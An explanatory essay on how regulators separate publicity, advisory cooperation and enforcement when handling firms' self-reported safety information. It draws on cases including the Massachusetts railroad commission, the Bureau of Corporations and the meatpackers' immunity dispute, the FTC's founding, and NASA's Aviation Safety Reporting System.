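# Separating publicity, cooperation and enforcement in agencies that collect firms' safety information

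## What are publicity, cooperation and enforcement, and why do they conflict?

Government agencies that oversee dangerous industries get much of their information from the firms themselves. An inspector may visit a chemical works or a hospital only a few days a year, while the people who work there every day see problems such as a valve that sticks or a nurse almost giving a drug to the wrong patient. Agencies therefore invite firms to report such problems, and some laws require it.

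The collector is the body that first receives these reports, and it can use them in three ways. Publicity means making a firm's safety information public so that customers, investors, voters or legislators can act on it. Cooperation means using the information to advise the firm and its industry, without seeking a penalty. Enforcement means using it to order changes, impose penalties or prosecute. Some agencies do all three, but lawmakers have made different choices for different industries about whether an agency should.

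### One report and what becomes of it

In an invented example, a chemical firm keeps a flammable liquid in a tank with two relief valves, which open when the pressure climbs too high. One night the pressure climbs and the first valve sticks, but the second opens and nobody gets hurt. The firm writes to the safety agency, giving the model of the valve that stuck, the repairs made since the incident, and the date of the last service, which was eleven months late. Reporting one's own failure or violation in this way is called self-reporting. An event that could have caused harm but did not is called a near miss.

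Suppose the agency puts the letter on its website. Neighbours read it, an insurer raises the premium, and a rival's salesman takes a printout to meetings. Some of this pressure is intended, because it gives the firm a strong reason to service its valves on time. But a competitor that had the same fault and kept quiet loses nothing. Next time the manager will write a shorter letter, or none if no law requires one. In *Regulatory Monitors* (2019), a study of the American officials who inspect and examine firms, Rory Van Loo lists this among the known drawbacks of transparency, noting that firms may share less to avoid stricter regulation.

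If the agency instead keeps the firm's name to itself, sends an engineer to find out why the valve stuck, and warns every plant that uses the model, the firm has gained something by reporting and will probably report again. But the neighbours still do not know about the tank, and a firm that skipped its maintenance has learned that it can do so with little consequence.

In a penalty case, the agency's lawyers instead use the letter as their main evidence to fine the firm for servicing the valve late. Other firms may well service their valves sooner, but they will also notice that the evidence came from the firm's own letter. From then on, the firm's lawyer reads each letter before it goes out and removes the service date, the detail the engineer most needed.

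The three uses also conflict. Staff will show a visiting adviser less if they think her notes go to the legal department. If the agency promises no penalty in order to get a first letter, that promise limits what its lawyers can do when a later letter describes something much worse. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), the American report that put medical error on the political agenda, found that holding providers to account and learning from their errors are compatible in concept but hard to do at the same time.

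### Kinds of report

The severity of the conflict depends on whether the law requires the report. Firms can stop making voluntary disclosures but not required ones, at least legally. A single penalty case may be enough to end the voluntary disclosures. The Institute of Medicine based its recommendations on this difference. It wanted the law to require hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries to state governments, with the analyses open to the public and follow-up against the hospitals where needed. It wanted near misses to go to separately run voluntary systems under legal protection.

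A legal duty to report does not remove the problem, though. Colorado's mandatory programme received 17 reports in its first two years; ten years later it received more than 1,000. New York's received about 20,000 a year. Differences that large are hard to explain by medicine alone, and the Institute of Medicine noted a general belief that underreporting affected every such programme. Firms also control what goes into a required report, and several states complained that hospitals' reports were inadequate and uneven.

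A death or serious injury is hard to conceal, so a firm that reports one reveals little that the agency would not soon have learned. A near miss may leave no trace outside the firm, so candour matters most for these events, which the agency is least able to check. The public demand for punishment is also usually weaker after a near miss, because nobody was harmed.

Companies and employees have different reasons to withhold safety information. A company considers the fine, the lawsuits and the lost sales, while an employee considers her licence and her job, and she may reveal things that her employer would have kept back. In the Institute of Medicine's view, reports from organisations signal some commitment to fixing the system, and reports from individuals add what frontline staff see. Protections that persuade individuals to report may not persuade companies. For example, de-identification,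 the removal of whatever would show who made a report or which firm it concerns, can hide one nurse among thousands, but deleting a firm's name may hide very little in an industry of four firms.

### Four degrees of separation

At one end, a single office does everything. The closest example in Van Loo's study is the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which does not organise its inspectors as a separate group. Once inspectors find more than a minor violation, they work with the agency's lawyers. Engineers and lawyers often decide on sanctions, negotiate with firms and write legal briefs together. Van Loo sees a benefit in having both someone who knows the science and someone trained in law review each important decision. Under this arrangement, the tank firm's letter would routinely reach the lawyers.

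The next degree is a firewall, a rule or structure that stops one office of an agency from passing information to another. Separate offices alone do not create one. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's examiners and enforcement lawyers work in different offices but coordinate some of their actions. The separation is stricter for the workplace advice that American states give employers under agreements with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator. OSHA's regulation *Relationship to enforcement* requires the advisers to have their own managers and prohibits giving OSHA the employer's identity or the visit file for use in compliance work. The rule has exceptions, including when an employer fails to remove an imminent danger. Oklahoma's *Request an OSHA Consultation* promises employers that consultants will not issue citations or report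 possible violations to enforcement staff.

With two agencies, the collector and the enforcer answer to different heads. Canada's Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents in the air, on railways, at sea and in pipelines, while Transport Canada regulates. The board's founding statute, published by the Department of Justice Canada, makes public reporting part of the board's purpose but leaves fault and liability outside its function. The board therefore reports publicly but does not enforce. It still passes some information to the regulator. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #9 for Transport, Infrastructure and Communities* records that Nick Stoss, then the board's head of investigation operations, told members of parliament in 2006 that the board must notify Transport Canada of any serious regulatory infraction it sees. Transport Canada then conducts its own investigation.

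The furthest degree of separation is a third-party collector, a body outside the regulator that gathers reports for the regulator to learn from and has no power to penalise those who report. NASA, the American space agency, does this with pilots' reports. The collector can remove names before the regulator sees the reports.

England may soon move between two of these degrees, from separate agencies to one agency with a firewall. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates patient safety problems, keeps its evidence confidential and penalises nobody. A government bill would abolish it and transfer its role to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care, behind what the Nuffield Trust's *What does the Health Bill do* (2026) describes as an "internal wall". According to Patient Safety Learning, the CQC has told members of parliament that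 the merger could put it on both sides of a single court case, with its regulatory arm applying to use a confidential report and its investigators opposing the application.

### Immunity and use restrictions

Lawmakers can attach a use restriction to any of the four arrangements. A use restriction bars people from using a report for a stated purpose, such as imposing a penalty or bringing a lawsuit, but they may still prove the same facts from other sources. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may not use a report made to NASA, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA can still act if it learns of the violation some other way (FAA, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, 2021).

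Transactional immunity goes much further, protecting a witness from prosecution for the matters he testified about, whatever other evidence the government has. The standard American example came out of railway regulation, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). An older statute had kept a witness's own words out of court but let prosecutors use them to search for other evidence. In 1892 the Court held that this protection was too narrow for the government to force a witness to testify against himself. Congress responded with the Compulsory Testimony Act of 1893, which covered hearings before the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator. Under the Act, nobody could be prosecuted or penalized "for or on account of any transaction, matter or thing" on which he testified.

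That was the basic form of federal immunity until 1970, when Congress replaced it with a ban on using the testimony and anything derived from it. In *Kastigar* the Court upheld the narrower protection, provided that prosecutors prove their evidence came from a wholly independent source.

If the tank firm's letter carried transactional immunity, it would block any penalty case about the valve, even if an inspector later found the service log herself. A badly run firm could then avoid penalties by confessing early and often. Under a use restriction that also covers derived information, an inspector who finds the log on a routine visit can bring a case, but she may have to show that she did not find it because of the letter. She can show that more easily if she never had access to the letter, so use restrictions and separation often work better together than either does alone.

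### Two other separations

Administrative lawyers have long argued about whether the officials who bring a case should also decide it. Van Loo briefly mentions this work as scholarship on how separating enforcers from adjudicators advances due process. It concerns fairness to the accused once a case has begun. An agency with independent judges could still hand every safety report to its prosecutors immediately, and the tank firm would be no more willing to submit one.

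A different worry is that an agency that promotes an industry will regulate it softly. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, but the agency still both promotes and regulates commercial space transport, according to the Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA's Safety Conflict*. Cooperation differs from promotion, although both involve officials helping firms. An engineer who explains why a valve stuck is trying to prevent a fire, and she can do that without caring whether the firm sells more chemicals. Cooperation carries a similar risk, however, because regular contact with businesses may make inspectors lenient, whatever their formal mandate, as Van Loo observes.

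### The opposing positions

Those who favour separation argue that people tell more to someone who cannot punish them. At a 2006 hearing in the House of Commons of Canada, the MP Ed Fast asked whether the country separated investigation from enforcement to make witnesses more forthright. "That's absolutely it," replied a witness from the safety board, who added that merging the functions was not something to encourage. Dr Benneyworth of the HSSIB made a similar case about the English bill in June 2026. She told members of parliament, in TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness*, that organisations across the country now invite her investigators in, and she worried that the merger might change that. Both witnesses help run separate bodies, and neither gave a count of reports lost or gained. Wendy Tadros, the Canadian board's acting chairman, gave a reason that does not depend on candour. She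 said in testimony on openparliament.ca that an investigator may need to criticise the regulator and so has to be independent of it.

Those who favour joint powers answer that a firm with nothing to fear may have little reason to report, or to fix what it reports. In economists' models, a firm will turn itself in if it expects to pay less that way than if it is caught. Joint powers also put the facts in front of officials who can act on them. In its evidence on the English merger, the CQC objected that a planned firewall would leave its investigators holding information that its regulators did not know about and could not use, as Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'* reports. That objection applies at least as strongly to a separate agency. Advice can also go unheeded when the agency giving it has no power to enforce it. The Canadian board's witnesses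 conceded that two of its recommendations on the stability of fishing vessels had "languished" for two or three years, until another accident investigation gave the board an occasion to press them again. It is harder to establish how joint powers affect reporting. The FAA runs a Compliance Program partly to encourage an open exchange of data with the firms it can penalise. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, examined the programme and found that the FAA had taken no steps to evaluate whether the programme met its goals.

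## Why did the United States first try agencies that could only investigate and publish?

In 1869 Massachusetts gave a board of railroad commissioners the power to investigate, report and recommend, but almost no power to compel, because legislators were reluctant to hand their own authority to officials. In 1903 Congress created the Bureau of Corporations with similar powers over large industrial companies, because it wanted facts about the trusts (combinations of companies that dominated industries such as oil and beef) before it wrote new laws about them. The men who ran the two agencies also came to believe that publicity and advice often did more good than prosecution.

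### The Massachusetts railroad commissioners

According to Crafts's *State Railroad Commissions* (1883), Boston merchants and Massachusetts manufacturers wanted the railways supervised. Most railway companies distrusted the idea, but the shrewder managers expected that defeating a mild bill would lead to a harsh one later. The bill was mild enough to pass with little opposition. Crafts admired the board it created and wrote for a railway trade paper, so his account may be more favourable than a passenger's would have been.

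The governor of Massachusetts appointed three commissioners, who could not work for a railway in the state or own shares in one. The companies had to give them any information they requested about the condition and running of the lines. The commissioners had to investigate every accident that killed someone. If they thought a line needed repairs, a better station or lower fares, they told the company in writing and described the matter in their annual report to the legislature. They usually had no power to do more.

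Lawbreaking was an exception. If a company kept violating a general law or its own charter after a written notice, the commissioners reported it to the attorney general, who decided whether to take it to court. A company could avoid referral by complying once warned.

Charles Francis Adams Jr., a lawyer who had studied railways and was reputedly the bill's author, shaped the board's policy for its first ten years. In 1874 he called the board "a species of lens" that could focus scattered public opinion on any company. A town would complain, often because twenty or more voters had petitioned it to, and the commissioners would hear both sides and publish a decision with their reasons. Because they could not order anything, they had to persuade people. A company that ignored a well-argued decision gave the public something definite to be angry about, and the legislature could turn the recommendation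 into a statute. Crafts thought the lack of direct power was the board's real strength, since it forced the commissioners to weigh their judgments carefully.

The rival method was to fix railway charges by law. Wisconsin had done this in 1874, and the next year Adams gave a speech there titled "Which Will Quickest Solve the Railroad Question: Force bills or Public Opinion?", according to the notes to *Looking Backward*. Massachusetts legislators were also interested in general rate cuts and asked the board to study them. The commissioners answered that no general rule would be fair, because companies had built and run their lines so differently that a reasonable charge on one could ruin another.

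### What publicity achieved in Massachusetts, and where it failed

The board needed comparable figures to inform the public, and at first it had none. Each company kept its books in its own way, some counted permanent improvements as running costs, and a company's return could be inconsistent with the previous year's. The commissioners spent much effort correcting returns before they asked the legislature to require uniform accounts, which it did. Commissioners in other states later adopted a similar system. Although the board relied on persuasion, it needed a legal requirement here because companies would not have standardised their books just to improve public debate.

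The board's hardest test in safety came in 1871, when a collision at Revere, on the Eastern Railroad, killed thirty-one people. At the time, Massachusetts railways hardly used the telegraph. They had no block signals, which keep two trains from being on the same stretch of track at once, and had not tried brakes that the driver could operate from the engine. The commissioners investigated, agreed a new code of rules with the managers of some of the main lines, and urged every company to adopt both the code and the new equipment. Many managers were doubtful but gradually gave way, and the Eastern, under new management, adopted everything the board had recommended.

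Crafts believed that these changes came years earlier than they would have without the board. He may be right, but he also reported that the crash had made managers afraid of paying heavy damages, a fear they would have had even without the board. The collision was also impossible to hide, so the commissioners did not need the Eastern to tell them about it.

By Crafts's account, when the commissioners made recommendations on complaints, the companies promptly complied with nearly all of them or reached some other settlement that satisfied the petitioners. The commissioners settled many complaints privately, by letter or in conversation with railway officials, and the published cases were only a small part of the total. They also inspected the lines alongside the companies' own experts, and managers came to them for advice. A good part of the commission's work was therefore cooperation, with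 publicity as a fallback, although the historian Thomas McCraw called it the "Sunshine Commission".

The commissioners themselves doubted for a time that public opinion would bring rates down. From 1871 to 1873 they proposed that the state take over the Fitchburg Railroad and run it in competition with the private lines. The legislature refused, and by 1874 Adams said that informed public opinion was the best available method for America. Public opinion had clear limits, however. In its first report the board had urged railways to carry coal and raw materials for the state's factories as cheaply as they could, but in 1883 those charges were still much higher than the charges for grain bound for Europe.

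The board also relied on the legislature's power to pass a law if a railway ignored its recommendations, and some railways outgrew that power. The Boston lawyer Louis Brandeis argued in *The New Haven* that neither the Massachusetts legislature nor any commission it created could regulate the important functions of the New Haven railway, which claimed rights under the laws of seven states. The board therefore could not back a recommendation to such a company with the threat of legislation. If publicity was going to work on businesses of that size, the federal government would have to try it.

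### The Bureau of Corporations

Congress put the Bureau of Corporations in the new Department of Commerce and Labor. The Bureau's *Report of the Commissioner of Corporations* (1904) reprints the governing section of the statute. The president appointed a commissioner, who could investigate the business of any company in interstate or foreign commerce except railways and other carriers, because the Interstate Commerce Commission already covered them. The commissioner could summon witnesses, put them under oath and demand documents. He reported his findings to the president, who was to use them in recommending laws to Congress. Only "as much thereof as the President may direct" would become public.

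The Bureau therefore collected information but did not control what was published. Its first commissioner, James Garfield, defended this arrangement by arguing that big investigations pried into citizens' private affairs, so someone had to sift the results before Congress and the public saw them. The arrangement also let the president decide which companies to expose. Theodore Roosevelt, the first president to hold this power, told Congress that the Bureau had authority "for the first time" to secure "proper publicity" for what large corporations did.

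The commissioner could not fine anyone, and he could give only the orders he needed to obtain information. If a witness defied him, he had to ask a federal court for help. Garfield thought the law also barred him from using his compulsory powers to gather or supply information for enforcing criminal laws, apart from the penalties in the Bureau's own statute. He explained that the Interstate Commerce Commission collected information mainly to enforce a law, while the Bureau collected it to help make one. Garfield had inferred what amounted to a use restriction from the Bureau's purpose, though Congress had not written one into the section.

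Garfield wanted to avoid prosecutions for several reasons. In March 1904 he advised his superior, the secretary of commerce and labor, that the Bureau had neither the mandate nor the staff to search for antitrust violations (Garfield 1904, *Letter from James Rudolph Garfield to George B. Cortelyou*). The Bureau was small and had spent less than $82,000 in its first sixteen months. Garfield also thought the antitrust laws were misconceived because they tried to stop every combination of companies, reasonable or not. He preferred laws against particular abuses, such as secret discounts, and outlined a federal licence for companies that traded across state lines.

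Some of the facts Congress needed were public, but companies held the rest as business secrets. Garfield promised to ask companies for them directly. A company would have to hand over any information the government was entitled to, voluntarily or under compulsion, but he would use no "detective method" to find information it was not entitled to. His stated policy was "to cooperate with, not antagonize, the business world", and to suggest new laws rather than start criminal cases. Herbert Knox Smith, who succeeded him in 1907, took broadly the same approach.

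Almost all of this concerned business conduct. The Bureau asked about prices, costs, profits, ownership and railway favours, and seldom about anything that might injure a worker or a customer. Its history is therefore only a limited guide to safety reporting, and is more useful for judging whether an agency can keep a promise about information than for estimating how many dangers go unreported. A company must record its prices to trade, so an official with access to its ledgers can find them, but many near misses leave no such record. A meat company that feared prosecution could bargain over which books to open, but it could not easily get rid of them.

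### The meatpackers and their immunity

In March 1904 the House of Representatives passed the Martin resolution, which ordered an investigation of an alleged combination among the big beef companies. The Bureau conducted the investigation. Its agents collected cattle and beef prices from independent packers, shopkeepers and others, but the suspected companies did nearly half the country's beef business, so Garfield could not complete the inquiry without them.

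The court's opinion in *United States v. Armour & Co* (Humphrey, 1906) describes how Garfield got the companies' records. He told them what the law allowed him to demand, and demanded it. They took legal advice and concluded that they had no right to refuse. They still haggled, and in some instances he accepted less than he had first requested. He issued no subpoena, and although he had intended to put people under oath, he saw no need once his agents had seen the original books.

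The Justice Department was prosecuting the companies and some individuals for conspiring to restrain trade, a crime under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law. It asked Garfield for his evidence, but he refused because he had promised the packers that nobody would use it to prosecute them. The department kept asking, and Garfield eventually handed it over on the president's orders.

Before the trial reached the question of guilt, the defendants claimed immunity. The Bureau's statute gave its witnesses the same immunities as witnesses before the Interstate Commerce Commission, so the transactional immunity of the 1893 Act also applied to the Bureau's witnesses. The packers had given Garfield their records without a subpoena or an oath, so the government replied that they were volunteers rather than witnesses.

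The companies lost quickly because, nine days before the ruling, the Supreme Court had decided in *Hale v. Henkel* that the right not to incriminate oneself belongs to the individual witness. The Court reasoned that a company owes its existence and privileges to the state, so the state can inspect its books to see whether it has abused those privileges. Because the immunity statutes were a substitute for the personal right, Humphrey concluded that they did not protect companies either.

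For the individuals, he began with Congress's main purpose for the Bureau, which he thought was to learn how the corporation laws were working so that Congress could improve them. Punishing offenders was at most a secondary aim, since plenty of laws already covered that and a large department enforced them. Broad immunity served the main purpose because people who knew they were safe would probably talk willingly.

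Humphrey then asked whether the packers had acted under compulsion. He concluded that they had, because an official with a right to demand information had demanded it from people with no right to refuse. The haggling did not change this, since every approach had come from the government. The missing subpoena did not matter either, because a subpoena only brings a witness before the official. Nor did the lack of an oath, because an oath exists to secure the truth and Garfield already had the original books. Humphrey said that "the law never puts a premium on contumacy" (stubborn disobedience), and insisting on these formalities would reward people who resisted a lawful demand over people who obeyed it.

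In case his first basis for the ruling failed, he also held that another immunity clause, in an appropriations law of February 1903, covered the evidence Garfield had passed to the prosecutors. That clause did not mention subpoenas.

Government lawyers warned that guilty people would now rush to tell the commissioner their secrets to gain immunity. Humphrey answered that anyone who came forward unasked would be a volunteer and get nothing. That removed the reason to rush, but it was an odd result for an agency that wants voluntary disclosure, because a manager was safe only if he waited for Garfield's demand. Humphrey directed the jury to find for the individuals on the immunity pleas and against the companies.

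### Roosevelt's objection and the law of 1906

Roosevelt's *Special Message* (1906), sent to Congress in April, called the result a "miscarriage of justice". His best argument was that, under the ruling, a few questions from the Bureau could bar prosecution even when the Justice Department had discovered the crime on its own. He wanted the Bureau, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Justice Department each to do its work without undue interference from the others.

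Roosevelt also denied that Garfield had done anything wrong. He quoted an exchange in court in which the packers' lawyer agreed that nobody claimed Garfield had promised immunity. But Humphrey had found that Garfield promised not to let prosecutors use the evidence. Both statements can be true, because a promise to restrict the use of evidence is not a promise of immunity. Once the president had overridden Garfield's promise, the packers' remaining protection was the much wider immunity in the statute. If the government had honoured that promise and kept the Bureau's files from the prosecutors, it would have had a stronger argument for limiting the immunity.

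Roosevelt's order also exposed a weakness in the Bureau's position. The Bureau was outside the Justice Department, but both answered to him, and there was no barrier to sharing information between them.

On 30 June 1906, Congress limited immunity under these statutes to natural persons who testified or produced evidence under oath when subpoenaed. Companies got no immunity, and neither did managers who answered informal questions. Those who qualified still received transactional immunity. The change solved the prosecutors' problem, but it brought back the incentive that Humphrey had called "absurd and un-American", because a careful lawyer would now tell a manager to wait for a subpoena rather than answer a commissioner's letter.

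### Steel, farm machinery and oil

The Bureau could still get cooperation if a company trusted the president. In November 1905, while the packers' case was under way, Roosevelt and Garfield met Elbert Gary, the chairman of US Steel, at the White House. Gary agreed to open the company's books to the Bureau, which would use them to inform the president's recommendations to Congress. The president would settle disputes about what to publish. International Harvester, which made farm machinery, reached a similar understanding early in 1907.

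The Justice Department prepared an antitrust suit against Harvester later that year, and Smith advised Roosevelt against it. He argued that the government should judge large companies by their conduct and should not punish one that had cooperated. He also warned that a suit would turn the banker J. P. Morgan's interests, which had supported the administration's policy, into opponents. Roosevelt put the suit off. His successor, William Howard Taft, did not feel bound by understandings that rested only on Roosevelt's word, and his administration sued US Steel in 1911 and Harvester in 1912.

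Standard Oil got different treatment. In 1906 the Bureau published a report on the transport of petroleum that accused railways of favouring the company, which Standard Oil denied. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which replaced the Bureau in 1915, says the report made recommendations that Congress adopted in the Hepburn Act of 1906, which strengthened railway regulation. It also says the Bureau's investigation of the oil industry "facilitated the government's prosecution of Standard Oil". The government sued in November 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order breaking the company up.

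Roosevelt and his commissioners would have said that Standard Oil's conduct was worse, and that the whole point was to distinguish good trusts from bad ones. But a company deciding how much to tell the Bureau could not be sure which kind they would consider it. Publication also made any promise to keep information from prosecutors much less useful, because government lawyers could read the Bureau's published findings without anyone having to order a reluctant commissioner to hand over a file.

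### The debate of 1914

The Standard Oil decision of 1911 unsettled people on both sides of the trust question. The Supreme Court broke up the company but also held that the Sherman Act forbade only unreasonable restraints of trade, which left judges to decide what was reasonable. According to *A Brief History*, the Senate began an inquiry that year into what changes the law needed, which laid the groundwork for the legislation of 1914.

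By then even Roosevelt, the Bureau's best-known champion, wanted more than publicity. Winerman's *Origins of the FTC* (2003) describes his plan for an enlarged Bureau that would control the trusts through government supervision and largely replace lawsuits, backed by the power to regulate prices directly. Companies would cooperate with such an agency partly because of what it could do to them if they refused.

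Woodrow Wilson, who defeated both Roosevelt and Taft in 1912, started from a narrower idea. In January 1914 he asked Congress for a commission that would supply information, publicity and guidance. He did not want it to make the kind of deals with monopolies that critics thought Roosevelt had made with US Steel and Harvester. The House passed a bill along these lines, sponsored by James Covington of Maryland. It would have created a stronger and more independent version of the Bureau, with wide powers to demand reports but no power to order a company to change its conduct.

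The lawyer George Rublee, who worked with Brandeis, and Representative Raymond Stevens of New Hampshire thought this was too weak. An antitrust suit could take years, and a small competitor might be out of business before it ended. They wanted Congress to outlaw unfair methods of competition in general terms and let the commission order firms to stop them early, without criminal penalties. Opponents complained that "unfair" was so vague that the commissioners would in effect be making the law. Wilson switched to the stronger plan in June, the Senate adopted it, and the House accepted it in the final bill. Wilson signed the Federal Trade Commission Act on 26 September 1914.

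Business groups took part in the commission's founding. *Competition for Antitrust*, a paper on the role of the National Civic Federation, treats the founding as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, and calls the business-linked federation crucial to the outcome. Companies had reasons to want a commission, but the wish to know what the law allowed would explain much of their support. That wish alone does not show that they got the agency they would have designed.

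Section 5 of the Act declared unfair methods of competition unlawful. If the commissioners had reason to believe that a company was using one, they could issue a complaint, hold a hearing and order the company to stop. They could not fine it, and if it disobeyed they had to ask a federal appeals court to enforce the order. Section 6 continued and expanded the Bureau's work. The commissioners could investigate companies, require annual or special reports from them, and recommend legislation. They could also publish what they learned, except trade secrets and the names of customers, when they judged it to be in the public interest. Under the Bureau's statute, the president had decided what to publish.

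The same five commissioners exercised both sets of powers, and the Act put no barrier between the two. A company answering a section 6 questionnaire was writing to the people who could open a section 5 case against it. The Bureau's last commissioner, Joseph Davies, became the commission's first chairman.

Publicity became a smaller part of the FTC's work over the following century. Pautler (2018), a former deputy director of the agency's Bureau of Economics, writes that reporting on industries to the public was long ago the economists' primary role. They now mainly advise the FTC's lawyers and commissioners on enforcement cases. He attributes such shifts to the views of the agency's leaders, changes in economics and the mood of the times, so combining publicity and enforcement in 1914 is at most part of the explanation.

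## Why do pilots report to NASA and not to their regulator?

In 1975 the FAA set up a programme to collect aviation safety reports. Like the Federal Trade Commission, it had power over the people it asked for information, and hardly anyone used the programme. Within a year the FAA had handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which had no power over anyone's licence. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since, with FAA funding.

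### The crash of flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, outside Washington. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and went down to 1,800 feet too early. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

A United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks before. According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), the pilots told their company, which had recently begun taking anonymous reports from its crews. United warned its other pilots and notified the FAA, but there was no established way to warn pilots at other airlines. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, writes that the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information.

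The United crew had hidden nothing, so the crash was a reason to share reports more widely, but not in itself a reason to keep them from the regulator. The case for doing that came from the FAA's first attempt to collect reports.

### The FAA's own programme

In its May 1975 circular, the FAA asked pilots, controllers and anyone else who used the airspace to write to a study group at its Washington headquarters. If one person involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would not discipline anyone involved, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. People filing reports could also tick a box asking for anonymity "to the extent permitted by law".

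According to AOPA, no reports had arrived in the first six months. But Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, cites a roughly tenfold rise in reports once NASA took over, which implies at least a few had arrived before then.

In the 1960s and early 1970s, pilots and controllers supplied information for the FAA's study of near collisions in the air, and many believed that the agency had manipulated the data or left some out. The FAA also runs air traffic control, so it would be collecting complaints about its own work. A safety consultant for a consumer group later told Congress that independent findings might cast doubt on FAA policy. The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, told the FAA that if it wanted a reporting system, someone else had to receive the reports.

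NASA suited both sides because it neither disciplined pilots nor directed their flights, and its Ames Research Center in California was already studying human error in flying. NASA and the FAA signed an agreement in August 1975, and NASA began taking reports on 15 April 1976. The main aviation organisations would not recommend the system to their members until the FAA agreed to keep airlines' names and the make and model of aircraft out of the database. The system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

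The waiver of discipline was almost the same in both years, so it cannot explain the difference. The main change was who received the reports. The organisations' support must have helped too, but they had withheld it while the FAA was collecting the reports.

### One report through the system

Suppose an airline captain misreads an instruction and climbs above the altitude a controller assigned her. Nobody is hurt. That evening she describes what happened and why on a NASA form, which has a strip for her name and telephone number.

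An analyst first screens the form. NASA sends evidence of a crime to the Justice Department and the FAA, and news of an accident to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, and the FAA. In both cases it includes the reporter's name, and it warns people not to send it such reports. The analyst also looks for urgent dangers, which NASA passes on quickly after removing the names. According to Eisenbraun, the screeners did not look for violations of flying rules.

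If the story is unclear, an analyst calls the captain. NASA then date-stamps the identification strip and returns it to her, by post or electronically, as proof that she filed. It keeps no copy, so it no longer has her name to give anyone.

The next step is to remove identifying details from the text. *The Promise of Collaborative Voluntary Partnerships* (Mills, 2010) describes this as slow work, because a report may name several people and only one airline may fly the route. At least two specialists also study the report to work out the cause and how the crew responded.

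Several reports together may reveal a fault that no single pilot could see. In one early case, a controller near Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet at night. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. His report was the second of its kind. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the local procedures.

NASA sends alerts to whoever can fix the problem, but it does not recommend a remedy. An official told Mills that the agency would lose its independence if it took a position, even a correct one. The public can search a database of de-identified reports, although in 2010 NASA had only enough money to enter about a fifth of the reports. Readers can learn from it how an incident happened but cannot use it to choose a safer airline.

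NASA usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received more than 2.3 million since 1976, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846, just over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. The FAA said in 2021 that confidentiality had never been breached under NASA's management.

These figures overstate how many people choose NASA over other collectors. By 2010, more than 62 per cent of the airline reports were copies from a separate programme in which employees report to their airline and the FAA together. NASA also acknowledges that no one can count the accidents the system has prevented.

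### What the FAA waives

Besides the use restriction on NASA reports, the captain has a safe harbour, a promise of reduced or no penalty for those who report on stated conditions. She needs it if the FAA learns of her mistake elsewhere, perhaps from the controller. Under the FAA's 2021 circular, the agency may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
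- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years;
- she proves that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

To claim the waiver, the pilot shows the FAA the stamped strip. The FAA then knows that she filed a report, but it still does not see what she wrote.

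The waiver was much wider at first. The FAA's 1976 circular gave the agency 45 days after an incident to ask NASA whether anyone had reported it. If someone had, or if the FAA missed the deadline, it generally waived discipline for everyone involved. A controller's report could therefore protect a pilot who did not know about it. Eisenbraun calls this transactional immunity. The waiver did not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA could still act on independent evidence of recklessness.

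In March 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would abolish the waiver and keep only the anonymity. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while the waiver had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems the reports described.

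John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, disputed the damage. He said about 28 per cent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not or could not ask NASA in time. He found faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures in another 40 per cent. If those shares apply to all 116 cases, about 37 remain over two years, which is real damage but much less than Bond's figure.

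The two sides compromised, and the new terms took effect on 1 July 1979. In a circular that June, the FAA limited the waiver to people who could prove they had reported, and denied it to anyone with a violation on record since the programme began in 1975. It later shortened that period to five years. Inspectors could now finish an investigation and record a violation even when they could not impose a penalty. In return, the FAA wrote the ban on using NASA's reports into its regulations. The ban had previously rested on an agreement between agencies.

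After 1979 a colleague's report no longer protected a pilot, so Eisenbraun expected several people to report the same incident, each to protect himself. Eisenbraun also expected some people with a violation on record to stop reporting.

### The programmes the FAA runs itself

Because NASA removes identifying details from the reports, the FAA could learn from them that crews were misreading a type of chart, but not which airline's maintenance department needed an inspection. The FAA has since built programmes in which it knows who is reporting.

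The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which began in 1990, is for companies. In the late 1980s, Continental Airlines hired former FAA inspectors to audit its operations. When Continental told its local FAA office about the violations they found, the FAA fined the airline. Airlines complained about excessive fines, and the FAA offered them a safe harbour.

According to Mills in 2010, an airline that reported its own violation to the FAA received a letter of correction instead of a fine of up to $25,000 for each aircraft movement, if it met certain conditions. It had to notify the FAA promptly, generally within 24 hours of finding the violation, and before the agency learned of it some other way. Southwest Airlines failed to notify the agency before it found out in 2008, according to AviationPros. The violation also had to be inadvertent, and it could not show that the airline was unqualified.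 The airline had to stop the violation immediately and agree with the FAA on a lasting fix, including a later audit to check that the fix had worked.

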